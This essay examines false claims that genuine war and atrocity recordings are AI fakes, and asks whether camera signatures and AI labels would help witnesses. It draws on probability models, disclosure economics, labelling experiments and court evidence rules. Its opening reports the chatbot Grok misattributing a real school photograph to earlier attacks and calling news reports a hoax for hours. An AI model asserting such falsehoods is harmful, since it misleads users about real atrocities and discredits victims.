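When people asked the chatbot Grok about a genuine picture of the ruined school, it attributed the picture to a 2021 attack in Kabul. It repeated the error for hours and called the news reports a hoax. It also attributed footage of the school to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan.

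None of the published accounts measures how many people who saw the accusations later saw a correction, or whether it changed their minds.

### Denials from other political sides

Some opponents of the Iranian government were among those who dismissed the Minab photograph as fake. The government's defenders had also dismissed evidence during the crackdown on protesters that January. Almasi, in *Iran’s internet blackout as media event*, describes commentators abroad who called videos of state violence fake, old or AI-generated, and who demanded impossible proof for every reported killing but accepted official denials without question. Almasi writes as a critic of the government and does not measure how many people these claims persuaded.

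Some of the evidence from that crackdown showed very little. People in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because raising a phone any higher might have attracted attention. In April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the January killings. Fact-checkers exposed the fake, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that it still helped the government cast doubt on genuine evidence.

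Many social media users dismissed a real video from Gaza as AI-generated because they distrusted the organisation behind it. The video, from May 2025, showed crowds waiting for food and cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which had American and Israeli backing. The users had good reason for their distrust, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign that the video was AI-generated. According to Alimardani and Rigot, the footage was real but the framing was deceptive. It suggested that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, while human rights organisations were reporting starvation in Gaza and killings of people who came to the foundation for food.

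Saeed Ismail, a young man from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users falsely accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to garbled English on his blanket, a common flaw in mass-produced textiles. He spent hours arguing that he was real.

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of his conversation with two others was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% believed him. Many people argued that AI could not yet produce the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others cited his reputation. These replies are not a representative sample of the Sudanese public, but they show that claiming a recording is AI-generated doesn't automatically persuade people.

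Mohamed also studied replies to an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to plan attacks on civilians. About 82% of the replies expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave involved AI. More often, people distrusted the man who had posted it. Some believed the recording and defended what the general seemed to say. In both cases, most commenters judged correctly whether the recording was authentic, but often for reasons that had little to do with the recording itself.

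### Does the doubt last?

Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false claim of fakery can work even if it is later disproved, because it only has to create "an interval of doubt". Anyone can call a picture fake immediately, but checking it takes time. By the time investigators finish, the accusation has spread and people have formed their view of the event. Even after the accusation is disproved, some will go on wondering whether a massacre was staged or a grieving mother was an actor. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about trials, where a claim of fakery can cause delay and expense without persuading the judges.

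The first part of the argument fits the Minab case, where Jha's claim had at least a day's head start. Some harms also happen before a correction appears, and it can't undo them. In June 2025, according to Alimardani and Rigot, some Iranians assumed that their government was exaggerating the danger of the strikes until they saw the consequences themselves. People in Tehran also struggled to tell real evacuation warnings from fake ones. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that AI fakes have not changed his investigative team's basic methods, but added, "it slows us down".

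It is less clear whether the doubt outlasts a good correction. In the Dutch experiment it lasted three days, but nobody corrected the false accusation during that time. In Schiff and colleagues' second study, a false claim that a scandal was misinformation raised a politician's support by 0.08 standard deviations, and a fact-check rejecting the claim removed almost all of the gain. This is encouraging, but the original effect was small, the scandal was reported in text, and the fact-check came straight after the false claim.

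Other experiments test corrections of fake videos. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation and that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the harm. But a study of more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people in 2021, described by PsyPost, found that fake videos harmed politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. If false claims that evidence is fake work the same way, someone might accept that the Minab photograph is genuine and still feel less sympathy for the families.

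None of these experiments tested what happens when people see an authentic picture of war, hear that it is AI-generated and learn days later that it is real. Researchers could test this by comparing those people's final beliefs with the beliefs of people who never heard the accusation.

Without such a test, the argument is hard to disprove, because its supporters can count even a failed denial as damage to the truth. Ardol's denial seems to have persuaded almost none of the people who replied to him, and the bystanders' videos from Minneapolis prevailed despite attempts to discredit them. Alimardani and Rigot have shown that there is an interval before a correction and that it can be harmful, but lasting damage after the correction remains a plausible guess.

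### Would a signature have helped?

If the main problem is the delay before evidence is verified, the best argument for signing is that it makes verification faster. A viewer can check a signature in moments, whereas verifying the Minab photograph meant searching for its source and comparing it with a map. Alimardani and Rigot themselves recommend building provenance into cameras and editing software by default, along with protection for witnesses.

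*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents a model in which the liar's dividend on signed recordings falls to zero. That result can hold only if viewers see the signature, trust the signer and care whether the recording is genuine. In real cases, at least one of these conditions is often not met.

| Recording | Likely signer | Doubt a signature could answer | Doubt that would remain |
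|---|---|---|---|
| Graves at Minab | The camera, probably on a drone, or an Iranian agency when it published the picture | Whether it was AI-generated or from the Covid period | Whether someone had staged the scene |
| Gaza aid site | The camera of whoever filmed the crowd | Whether the video was AI-generated | Whether it gave a fair picture of the foundation |
| Saeed Ismail's pictures | His phone | Whether his pictures were AI-generated | Whether his appeal for money was honest |
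| Ardol's conversation | The phone or recorder that captured it | Whether AI had made the voices | What the speakers meant |
| Blood in Shiraz | A witness's phone | Whether the picture was AI-generated, and perhaps when and where someone took it | Whose blood it was and who had shed it |

The identity of the signer matters most at Minab. If Iran's foreign ministry had signed the photograph, that would have proved that the ministry published it, which nobody disputed. The government's opponents would have been unlikely to believe its other claims about the photograph. A certificate from a foreign camera maker would have been more persuasive, because Iranian officials would not have controlled it. A trusted timestamp from March 2026 would have made the Indonesian story very hard to maintain. But few drones sign their footage, and the ministry and X would both have had to preserve the signature.

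The accusers might still have rejected it. Someone who thinks a funeral "looks like a performance" can drop the AI claim and say instead that actors dug the graves. Alt News had already corrected several of Jha's claims, but he kept making new ones. The commentators Almasi describes would probably have found another objection too, since they were demanding proof that nobody could supply.

Many of the people who saw Jha's post, however, may have had no fixed opinion about the photograph. In the experiments, false claims swayed people with little reason to favour the liar, including Germans who had no vote in American elections and Americans from the opposing party. People swayed by a false claim might also be swayed by a quick, trustworthy answer. A signature would have been useful to them even if it never persuaded the accuser.

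In Gaza, a provenance signature would have helped the propagandists. It would have proved that the cheering crowd was real, and viewers who take an authenticity mark as a sign of honesty might have trusted the message more. Viewers lacked information about what happened outside the frame.

The Shiraz photographs are the strongest case for signing because, like a video filmed in a bare cell, they gave investigators little to compare with other sources. A signed time and location could have made them much more useful to anyone willing to consider the evidence, but could also have endangered the photographer.

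### Has anyone cited a missing credential?

In the published accounts of these denials, nobody dismissed a recording because it lacked a credential. The accusers pointed to the lighting, a blanket, a supposed earlier source or the reputation of whoever posted the recording. Missing credentials may not have come up because provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the Iran war, as Alimardani put it, and few viewers had any reason to expect a credential on the photograph of the graves.

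The critics' fear that people will dismiss recordings for being unsigned is therefore still a prediction. It could come true if commentators like those who demanded impossible proof after the January crackdown start demanding signatures too.

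## What should a missing signature tell a careful viewer?

Suppose Nadia's video has neither a camera's signature nor an AI label when it reaches a viewer. How much less the viewer should believe it depends mainly on how many authentic recordings like hers carry a signature.

### A small probability model

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, can put numbers on this. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in science, writes the rule in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a recording is authentic, and the evidence is that it has neither mark. The calculation needs three quantities:

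- p is the probability that the recording is authentic, as the viewer sees it before looking for marks. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 75% means odds of 3.
- c is the share of authentic recordings that arrive with a valid signature from the camera.
- m is the share of fakes that arrive with an AI label.

To keep things simple, assume that no fake has a valid signature and no authentic recording has an AI label. A share 1 − c of authentic recordings then has neither mark, and so does a share 1 − m of fakes:

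odds that an unmarked recording is authentic = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/(1 − m)

Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability. The table starts from even odds.

| Authentic recordings signed (c) | Fakes labelled (m) | Chance that an unmarked recording is authentic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 49% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second row is easy to check by counting. If cameras sign half of 100 authentic recordings and none of 100 fakes, 50 authentic recordings and 100 fakes remain unmarked. A third of the unmarked recordings are then authentic, down from half. The 50 unmarked authentic recordings look less credible only because the other 50 are no longer in the same group, although nothing about the recordings themselves has changed.

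AI labels have the opposite effect, because they take fakes out of the pile. When c and m are equal, the two effects cancel out.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) correctly argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if it can't label everything else. In the second row, provenance raises belief in the signed recordings from 50% to 100% but lowers belief in the unsigned ones to 33%. Average belief across all 100 authentic recordings rises to 67%, but only the people who signed benefit.

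Forged signatures would barely change the figures for unsigned recordings. If 1% of fakes had a valid signature, the 33% would become 34%.

### The starting point and the other evidence

The result also depends on p, which differs from viewer to viewer. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, a 2026 essay in the Virginia Law Review Online, proposes treating authentication in court as a matter of "base rates of trust", and raises concerns about sources that some people are inclined to distrust. Such distrust means a lower p. With c at 50% and no AI labels, a viewer who began 80% sure of Nadia's video should end at 67%, while one who began at 20% should end at 11%.

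Other evidence can easily outweigh a missing signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a similar model, in which 90% of genuine recordings carry a manifest and 30% of all recordings are synthetic. An unsigned recording that passes a strong AI detector is 69% likely to be authentic, compared with 19% under the formula above, which doesn't include a detector. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic recordings would explain the whole difference, but detectors often do worse than that on war footage.

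Geolocation can also outweigh a missing signature. If the match between Nadia's video and the other evidence is eight times as likely for a real shooting as for a fake one, the odds in the table's second row rise from one to two to four to one, a probability of 80%. At a signing rate of 50%, a missing signature only halves the odds that a video is real.

### Whose signing rate?

The easiest mistake is to use the national signing rate for c, which should be the rate among authentic recordings made by people in Nadia's position. A viewer who reads that 90% of recordings in her country are now signed may conclude that Nadia's unsigned recording has a 9% chance of being authentic. But if only 2% of authentic recordings by people in Nadia's position arrive signed, the likelihood ratio is 0.98, and the probability falls from 50% to 49.5%, whatever the national rate.

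"People in Nadia's position" covers their nationality, the phones they own, the danger they face and how the file reached the viewer. If the video came through a messaging app that removes every manifest, c is zero for anything sent that way, and the viewer learns nothing from the missing signature.

The same reasoning can count heavily against a recording. Suppose someone emails an editor a photo and says it is the original file from his Pixel 10, a phone that signs every photo by default. If 95% of authentic originals arrive signed and the editor starts from even odds, an unsigned file has less than a 5% chance of being authentic. She should ask what happened to the signature, since there may be an innocent explanation, such as an editing program that removed it.

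Viewers will rarely know c exactly, but a rough guess is enough when c is low. If the rate for witnesses like Nadia is between 2% and 20%, the probability is between 49.5% and 44%. Precision matters much more when c is high, because raising it from 80% to 95% cuts the probability from 17% to 5%.

### When forgers avoid labelled tools

The labelling rate needs the same care, because the rate for all AI-generated videos may not apply to deceptive war fakes. Half of all AI-generated videos might carry a label, but most of them are advertisements, jokes and other things that nobody means to pass off as war footage. A forger can choose a tool that adds no mark, or remove the mark afterwards. If only 5% of deceptive war fakes carry a label, AI labelling alone raises the chance that an unmarked recording is authentic from 50% to 51%, compared with 67% if half of them did.

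This also means that the two kinds of mark don't offset each other as they seemed to. With c at 50% and m actually at 5%, an unmarked recording has a 34% chance of being authentic. A government could require both camera signatures and AI labels, expecting their effects to cancel out, and still leave witnesses with unsigned recordings almost as badly off as if it had required signatures alone.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models how creators decide whether to admit to using AI when viewers discount labelled content and platforms catch only some of those who hide it. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to deregulation. The model is about ordinary creators, but people who fake atrocities have far more to lose from a label, so they should be even less willing to add one.

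Labels that depend on the uploader's honesty can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how people credit AI use on social media, describes a creator who selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. It warns that someone could admit to removing a small object from a picture while hiding that AI had generated all of it. Viewers might then trust the fake more because the uploader seemed candid. The automatic marks that California requires avoid this problem, but they mostly catch forgers who are careless or in a hurry.

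### Why silence can be bad news

So far c has been a fixed number, but people who can sign choose whether to, and how viewers treat unsigned recordings will influence that choice. Economists have studied similar choices by sellers and companies since around 1980. Their theories are not about recordings, so they apply to signatures only by analogy.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box of zero to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If the box held three apples, the seller would gain by saying "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the true number.

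Smith shows how this happens in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only those above 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will assume that any student who doesn't has a 2.9, the average for the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now gains by revealing their grades, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain by disclosing.

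In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), the buyer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism" and assumes that a salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. Milgrom's two conditions are that communication is costless and that the buyer can detect that the salesman has withheld something.

If signing were free, safe and available to everyone, the same logic would apply to recordings. Every honest witness would sign, c would reach 100%, and viewers would be right to treat any unsigned recording as fake. This argument is the best theoretical support for the critics' fear because everyone in it behaves reasonably.

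### Why silence can be innocent

Real witnesses don't meet these conditions, because signing can be costly or impossible for them. Economists have shown that either obstacle is enough to stop the unravelling.

Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, reviews the research on costs, including Verrecchia's own model from 1983. If a company has to pay to reveal information, for instance because competitors will use it, it will stay silent unless the news is good enough to be worth the price. Investors know this and still cannot force the truth out. In the grades example, let proving a grade cost a student k grade points. The lowest grade worth proving, T, solves

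T − k = (2.0 + T)/2

where the right-hand side is the average grade of everyone below T. If k is 0.5, then T is 3.0. Students below 3.0 stay silent, and employers value them at 2.5. A student with a 2.9 has a better record than that, but would end up with only 2.4 after paying to prove it.

A signed original may tie a witness to her footage when soldiers search her phone. In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every company the same amount, so the companies that stay silent are those with weaker news. But a witness's danger probably grows with the importance of what she filmed, so some of the most valuable recordings may be among those that arrive unsigned.

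*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) covers the other exception. It examines why managers withhold information that would cost the company nothing to reveal. One explanation, set out in Smith's slides, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell them from managers who are withholding it. Smith adds that the same result holds if a manager has information but no credible way to convey it. A witness whose phone can't sign is in the same position.

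Suppose half the students in the example have no transcript. Employers will value a student who shows no transcript at about 2.83, well above the 2.0 that full unravelling would produce. Students who have transcripts with grades below 2.83 benefit from withholding them, because employers can't tell them apart from classmates who have none. Those classmates, whose true average is 3.0, are valued a little too low.

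*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that unravelling "is frequently incomplete" in practice, even where honest sellers could disclose information freely. For example, makers of healthy food tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often don't.

The person posting a recording may also be someone who could not have signed it. Grossman's seller owns the box and knows what is in it, but someone who reposts a stranger's video may not have the original or know whether it was signed.

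### What a mandate changes, and for whom

A law that makes new phones sign by default removes the effort of signing but not the danger. It also leaves fewer people with an obvious excuse for not signing. In the grades example, suppose the school sends out transcripts until only a tenth of students lack one. Employers will now rate a student who shows no transcript at 2.48 instead of 2.83. The students who still have no transcript average 3.0, as before, but employers rate them lower because more of their classmates have transcripts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar effect for recordings as "a price on not signing".

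How much a mandate harms a witness depends on whether viewers can tell which group she belongs to. In this invented example, a rich city and a war zone produce equal numbers of recordings. Authentic recordings and fakes are equally common in both places, and nobody labels AI output. A mandate raises the signing rate sharply in the city and hardly at all in the war zone.

| Source of the recording | Signing rate, before → after | Chance that an unsigned recording is authentic, before → after |
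|---|---|---|
| Rich city | 20% → 80% | 44% → 17% |
| War zone | 1% → 2% | 49.7% → 49.5% |
| Either, if the viewer can't tell which | 10.5% → 41% | 47% → 37% |

If viewers know that a video comes from the war zone, the mandate barely harms the video's maker. If they can't tell, or if a platform's software applies the same rate to everyone, she loses about ten percentage points because of phones bought in another country.

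The person who loses most is someone in the rich city who has an old phone or who switched signing off for her own safety, though critics mention her less often. Before considering any other evidence, a viewer who reasons perfectly should now give her recording only a 17% chance of being authentic. That estimate is right for such recordings as a group but too low for hers, which is authentic.

Once viewers accept that witnesses in a war zone can't sign, a forger will do best to claim that a fake comes from there, much as Dye's managers with bad news hide among those who have no news. If the number of fakes supposedly from the war zone doubled, an unsigned recording's chance of being authentic would fall from 49.5% to 33%. This fall would come from p, the viewer's starting point, with no change in the signing rate.

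Viewers who want to be fair to witnesses whose recordings are unsigned need a way, such as geolocation, to check that a recording was made where its maker says it was.

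## Do people distrust unsigned recordings once others are signed?

Real viewers glance at a badge, or notice that there isn't one, and scroll on. They don't work out what share of recordings are signed before deciding what to believe, so only experiments can show whether they would come to distrust Nadia's unsigned video as signing spreads.

Labels on other people's AI content could make her unlabelled video look more real (the implied truth effect), while authenticity marks on other people's recordings could make it look suspect. Researchers have measured the first effect several times, and it seems to be small. No known study has directly tested the second effect, the one critics fear.

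### AI labels and unlabelled images

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 877 German Instagram users each saw twelve posts. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained AI-generated or altered images that had circulated online, such as a picture of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants then rated whether each event had really taken place.

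Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100 (about 0.27 standard deviations). People who had seen labels also believed the unlabelled images more than the control group did, by about two points (0.057 standard deviations).

The gain was 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled fakes, and only the first was statistically significant. The study was too small to show that the two gains differ, though a larger gain for real photographs would be mildly good news for honest witnesses. The participants were also young (average age 31) and scored highly on internet skills.

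*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two larger survey experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants in total. As before, labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content look more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge the claims in 24 posts. Half the posts had real photographs and half had AI images, and half of each kind made a true claim. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw AI labels, and for one of them the researchers deliberately got a third of the labels wrong.

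Labels are meant to help people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, and in this experiment they raised the correct rejection rate slightly, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, such as pictures that someone had cropped or taken out of context. Labels did not detectably increase belief in true claims illustrated with real photographs, the category Nadia's video belongs to.

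Pawelczyk and colleagues did find a gain for real photographs, perhaps because they asked whether an event had happened rather than whether a caption was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that their own result may have arisen because viewers treated a missing AI label as a sign that a claim was true, or because they focused so much on spotting AI that they forgot about older kinds of deception. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Koltermann (2026), *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Höltervennhoff says that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments".

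That caution could cancel out the benefit to unlabelled content. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that seeing labelled AI images had almost no overall effect on how people judged later AI images without labels. They attribute this to two opposing effects of similar size, with the missing label making the later images seem more authentic and the earlier labels making people more sceptical in general. They tested only synthetic images, but the same scepticism could apply to Nadia's video. If AI labels became common enough to constantly remind people about fakes, she might lose more from the scepticism than she gained from having no label.

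### Authenticity marks and the images that carry them

The largest experiment on authenticity marks tested labels based on C2PA's Content Credentials. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024 and published the results in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026). Each participant saw previews of six news articles with pictures, three from an outlet that people in that country trust relatively highly, such as BBC News, and three from one they trust less, such as The Sun. The pictures had either no mark or one of three versions of the mark.

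The table shows how much each version raised average ratings compared with no mark, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Mark | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about where the image came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Logo with source, date, place and a note on edits | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details, including how the outlet checked the image | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

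Most of the benefit came from the details. A logo alone barely changed how credible the images seemed, and in the United States it didn't raise trust in the outlet. The experiment probably displayed the marks more prominently than a busy website would, and newsrooms that have tried them tend to prefer small ones. Less trusted outlets benefited slightly more than trusted ones.

These results support the claim that marks help the people who use them, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers chose mostly articles about finance and the economy to avoid polarising topics, and few people have a reason to call a picture of a stock exchange a deepfake. Every picture also came from a named news outlet, not from a stranger like Nadia.

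The study also can't show whether the marks reduced trust in unmarked pictures, because its design didn't include a group that never saw a mark. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of the mark for each outlet, so many participants saw marked pictures from one outlet and unmarked pictures from the other. Some participants may have seen no marks because an error gave them the unmarked version for both outlets.

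The figures in the table are therefore differences between marked and unmarked pictures, which could reflect a gain for the marked ones, a loss for the unmarked ones, or both. If full details put an outlet half a point ahead of an unmarked one, the marked outlet may have gained the full half point. It may also have gained 0.3 points while the unmarked outlet lost 0.2, because people who had just seen a detailed record found its absence suspicious. The second case would include the harm critics fear, even though the result would look like pure benefit.

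Trattner and colleagues found that the order of the outlets and articles made no difference to trust, but they did not report a separate result for unmarked pictures that people saw after marked ones. Someone could use their published data to compare the ratings of those pictures with the ratings of unmarked pictures that people saw first.

The AI-label research allows only a rough estimate of how much credibility unmarked pictures might lose. If the spillover from authenticity marks were also a fifth of the direct effect, full details on other pictures would lower the credibility of unmarked ones by about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and a logo would lower it by about 0.02. But the effects of an authenticity mark may not be the reverse of a warning's, and one short session can't show what happens after people see marks every day for years.

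Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and others put warnings on some false news headlines and found that headlines without warnings became more believable. Adding "Verified" labels removed that extra credibility. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "Human-made" labels on images for the same purpose, because they worry about fakes that escape labelling. Authentic recordings without a mark would presumably lose the extra credibility too, so labels meant to reduce trust in unlabelled fakes could also make people distrust authentic recordings.

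### When the record is broken

Some files will arrive with a damaged provenance record. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how viewers react to this. They built an imitation of Twitter and asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate nine pictures and videos. The participants then rated the same posts again with an icon on each that opened its provenance record.

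About half the participants saw only records that were complete and valid. The others saw some records marked "incomplete", which in C2PA's system can simply mean that someone edited the file with software that doesn't support the standard. They also saw some marked "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain these terms, because real platforms often introduce new labels without explaining them.

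Trust in honest posts, measured on a five-point scale, changed as follows among people who saw the mixed records:

| Record on an honest post | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| In order | +0.19 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 |
| Invalid | −1.14 |

Some suspicion of an invalid record is reasonable, but an incomplete record gives almost no indication of whether a picture is genuine. Viewers seemed to confuse the credibility of the record with that of the content. One participant wanted "incomplete credentials" replaced with something like "unreliable source". Participants still rated their understanding of the icons at 4.1 out of 5. Each of the two falls comes from a single news article, so the exact sizes may not apply to other content.

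The provenance records did help people recognise deceptive composite pictures. Trust in these fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points once viewers could see how they were made.

Feng and colleagues also found a small contrast effect. Viewers trusted posts with intact records 0.08 points more when some of the surrounding posts had broken records than when every record was intact. They apparently judged a post's mark partly by comparing it with the marks on other posts. If they make the same comparison when a post has no mark, Nadia's video could lose credibility just because the videos around it have marks.

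The experiment can't confirm this, because every post in the second round had an icon. California's display rule doesn't forbid platforms from putting a notice such as "no provenance data available" on unsigned recordings, and the experiment is better evidence of what might happen if they did. Viewers might interpret the notice much as Feng's participants interpreted "incomplete". If so, it would do Nadia more harm than leaving her video unmarked.

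### Many viewers already doubt real photographs

Unsigned recordings are losing credibility even when no other recordings carry authenticity marks. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, with either the news agency photograph that had accompanied it or an AI-generated picture of the same scene. The researchers later asked them whether the image was AI-generated.

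| Image | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, with AI label | 51.6% |

Without a credit or label, nearly half the participants called the real photograph AI-generated, about the same share as for the fake. Some may not have firmly believed this, since they had to answer yes or no and the question itself may have made them suspicious. But the result fits the experiment in which German viewers were undecided about whether a genuine clip of a politician had been manipulated.

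People who thought the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the outlet's newsletter, and they considered the outlet less accurate and trustworthy. This was true even when the photograph was real. But the researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, and readers who already dislike an outlet may be quicker to suspect its pictures.

To get around this problem, the researchers used the AI label, which they had assigned at random, to estimate the effect of being led to believe that an image is synthetic. This belief lowered people's ratings of the outlet. The estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether requests also fell.

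The agency credit on the real photograph, which worked like a simple authenticity mark without cryptography, reduced mistaken suspicion by only about four points. Many readers probably didn't notice it. People who overlook a mark will also overlook its absence, so marks too faint to help signed recordings are unlikely to hurt unsigned ones. Making the marks prominent enough to help also increases the risk to people like Nadia.

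### The missing experiment

Critics' main fear, that people will distrust unsigned recordings once others are signed, is plausible, but no one has measured it. Young and colleagues left the social effects of "non-uses" of provenance to later research. Measuring the effect would require showing people the same authentic, unsigned recording in feeds that differ only in whether other recordings are signed.

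Researchers could start with short, little-known clips from conflicts that investigators have already verified, and add an equal number of convincing AI fakes. They would then assign viewers at random to one of four feeds:

| Feed | Authentic clips with a mark | What appears on the other clips |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | Nothing |
| Marks | Half | Nothing |
| Marks and notices | Half | "No provenance data available" |
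| Marks and explanation | Half | Nothing, but viewers first read that many witnesses' phones can't sign |

The experiment should also randomize which authentic clips carry marks, so that every clip appears both with and without one. Viewers would watch several marked clips before rating the unmarked ones. The main result would be how much belief in the same unmarked authentic clips differs between the feed with marks and the feed without them.

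Bayes' theorem gives a benchmark for that difference. Belief in an unmarked clip should fall from 50% to 33% once half the authentic clips have marks. If it falls further, people are overreacting to missing marks. If it hardly moves, either the critics are wrong about how viewers behave or viewers haven't noticed the marks. Researchers should also measure belief in the fakes, because marks could make viewers better at telling real clips from fakes even while lowering belief in some real ones.

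The feed with an explanation would test whether it helps to tell people not to read much into a missing mark. This might not work, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect of warnings persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

In a further stage, closer to Nadia's situation, viewers would read after their first ratings that an official had called an unmarked clip a deepfake. If the accusation reduced trust in the clip more among viewers who had seen marks on other clips, signing would be strengthening the liar's dividend against people who can't sign.

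The number of viewers needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula is

viewers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect as small as the spillover from AI labels (0.057) would require about 4,800 people per group, or more than 19,000 for all four feeds. An effect of 0.2 would require only about 400 per group. If Trattner and colleagues had divided their 6,114 participants among these four feeds, they could have detected a loss of about 0.1. These figures assume one rating per person, and asking each person to rate several clips would reduce them.

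A twenty-minute experiment would still miss slow changes in what people expect. Large platforms in California must start showing provenance on 1 January 2027, so researchers who measure belief in unsigned footage before then would have a baseline for later years. Improving AI generators could also lower belief over that time, and a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effect from that of the provenance marks. Platforms could solve this by showing the marks to randomly chosen users first and letting independent researchers compare those users' belief in unsigned footage with everyone else's.

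## Do courts need a signature?

American federal courts don't require recordings to have a signature, and neither does the International Criminal Court (ICC). If Nadia could testify that she filmed the shooting, a federal judge would probably let a jury see her unsigned video on her word alone. A signature would matter more if she couldn't testify, or if the other side had real evidence that the video was faked.

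### How a recording gets before a jury

Anyone who offers a recording in federal court must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of this. The judge need only find that a reasonable juror could believe the recording is genuine. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that Nadia's video is authentic, but accepts that a reasonable juror could put the chance above half. The video meets the standard, and the jury decides whether to believe it. The judge can still exclude it for other reasons, such as unfair prejudice.

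A party usually meets this standard with a witness. Nadia could testify that the video shows what she saw from her window, and so could a neighbour who watched the same shooting. If nobody saw the event, a party can rely on distinctive details in the recording and the circumstances around it, or on evidence that the recording system produces accurate results. Lawyers often use the last method for security camera footage.

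Two newer rules, in force since December 2017, let a written certificate from a qualified person replace a witness in court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, where an examiner typically certifies that the copy has the same hash as the original. The other side must get notice and can object, and it can still tell the jury that the recording is fake.

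### Where a signature would fit

A C2PA signature fits these rules as written. An engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) that the phone's signing system works accurately, and an examiner could certify under Rule 902(14) that the file in court is an exact copy of the one on the phone. Nadia's lawyers could then use the time and device recorded in the manifest without calling either expert to testify.

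The certificate would be only as reliable as the system behind it. An engineer who knew that Nikon's Z6 III could sign another camera's picture could hardly have certified that the system was accurate. Trials also happen years after the events, and by then an expired credential may cause a checking tool to reject a genuine file.

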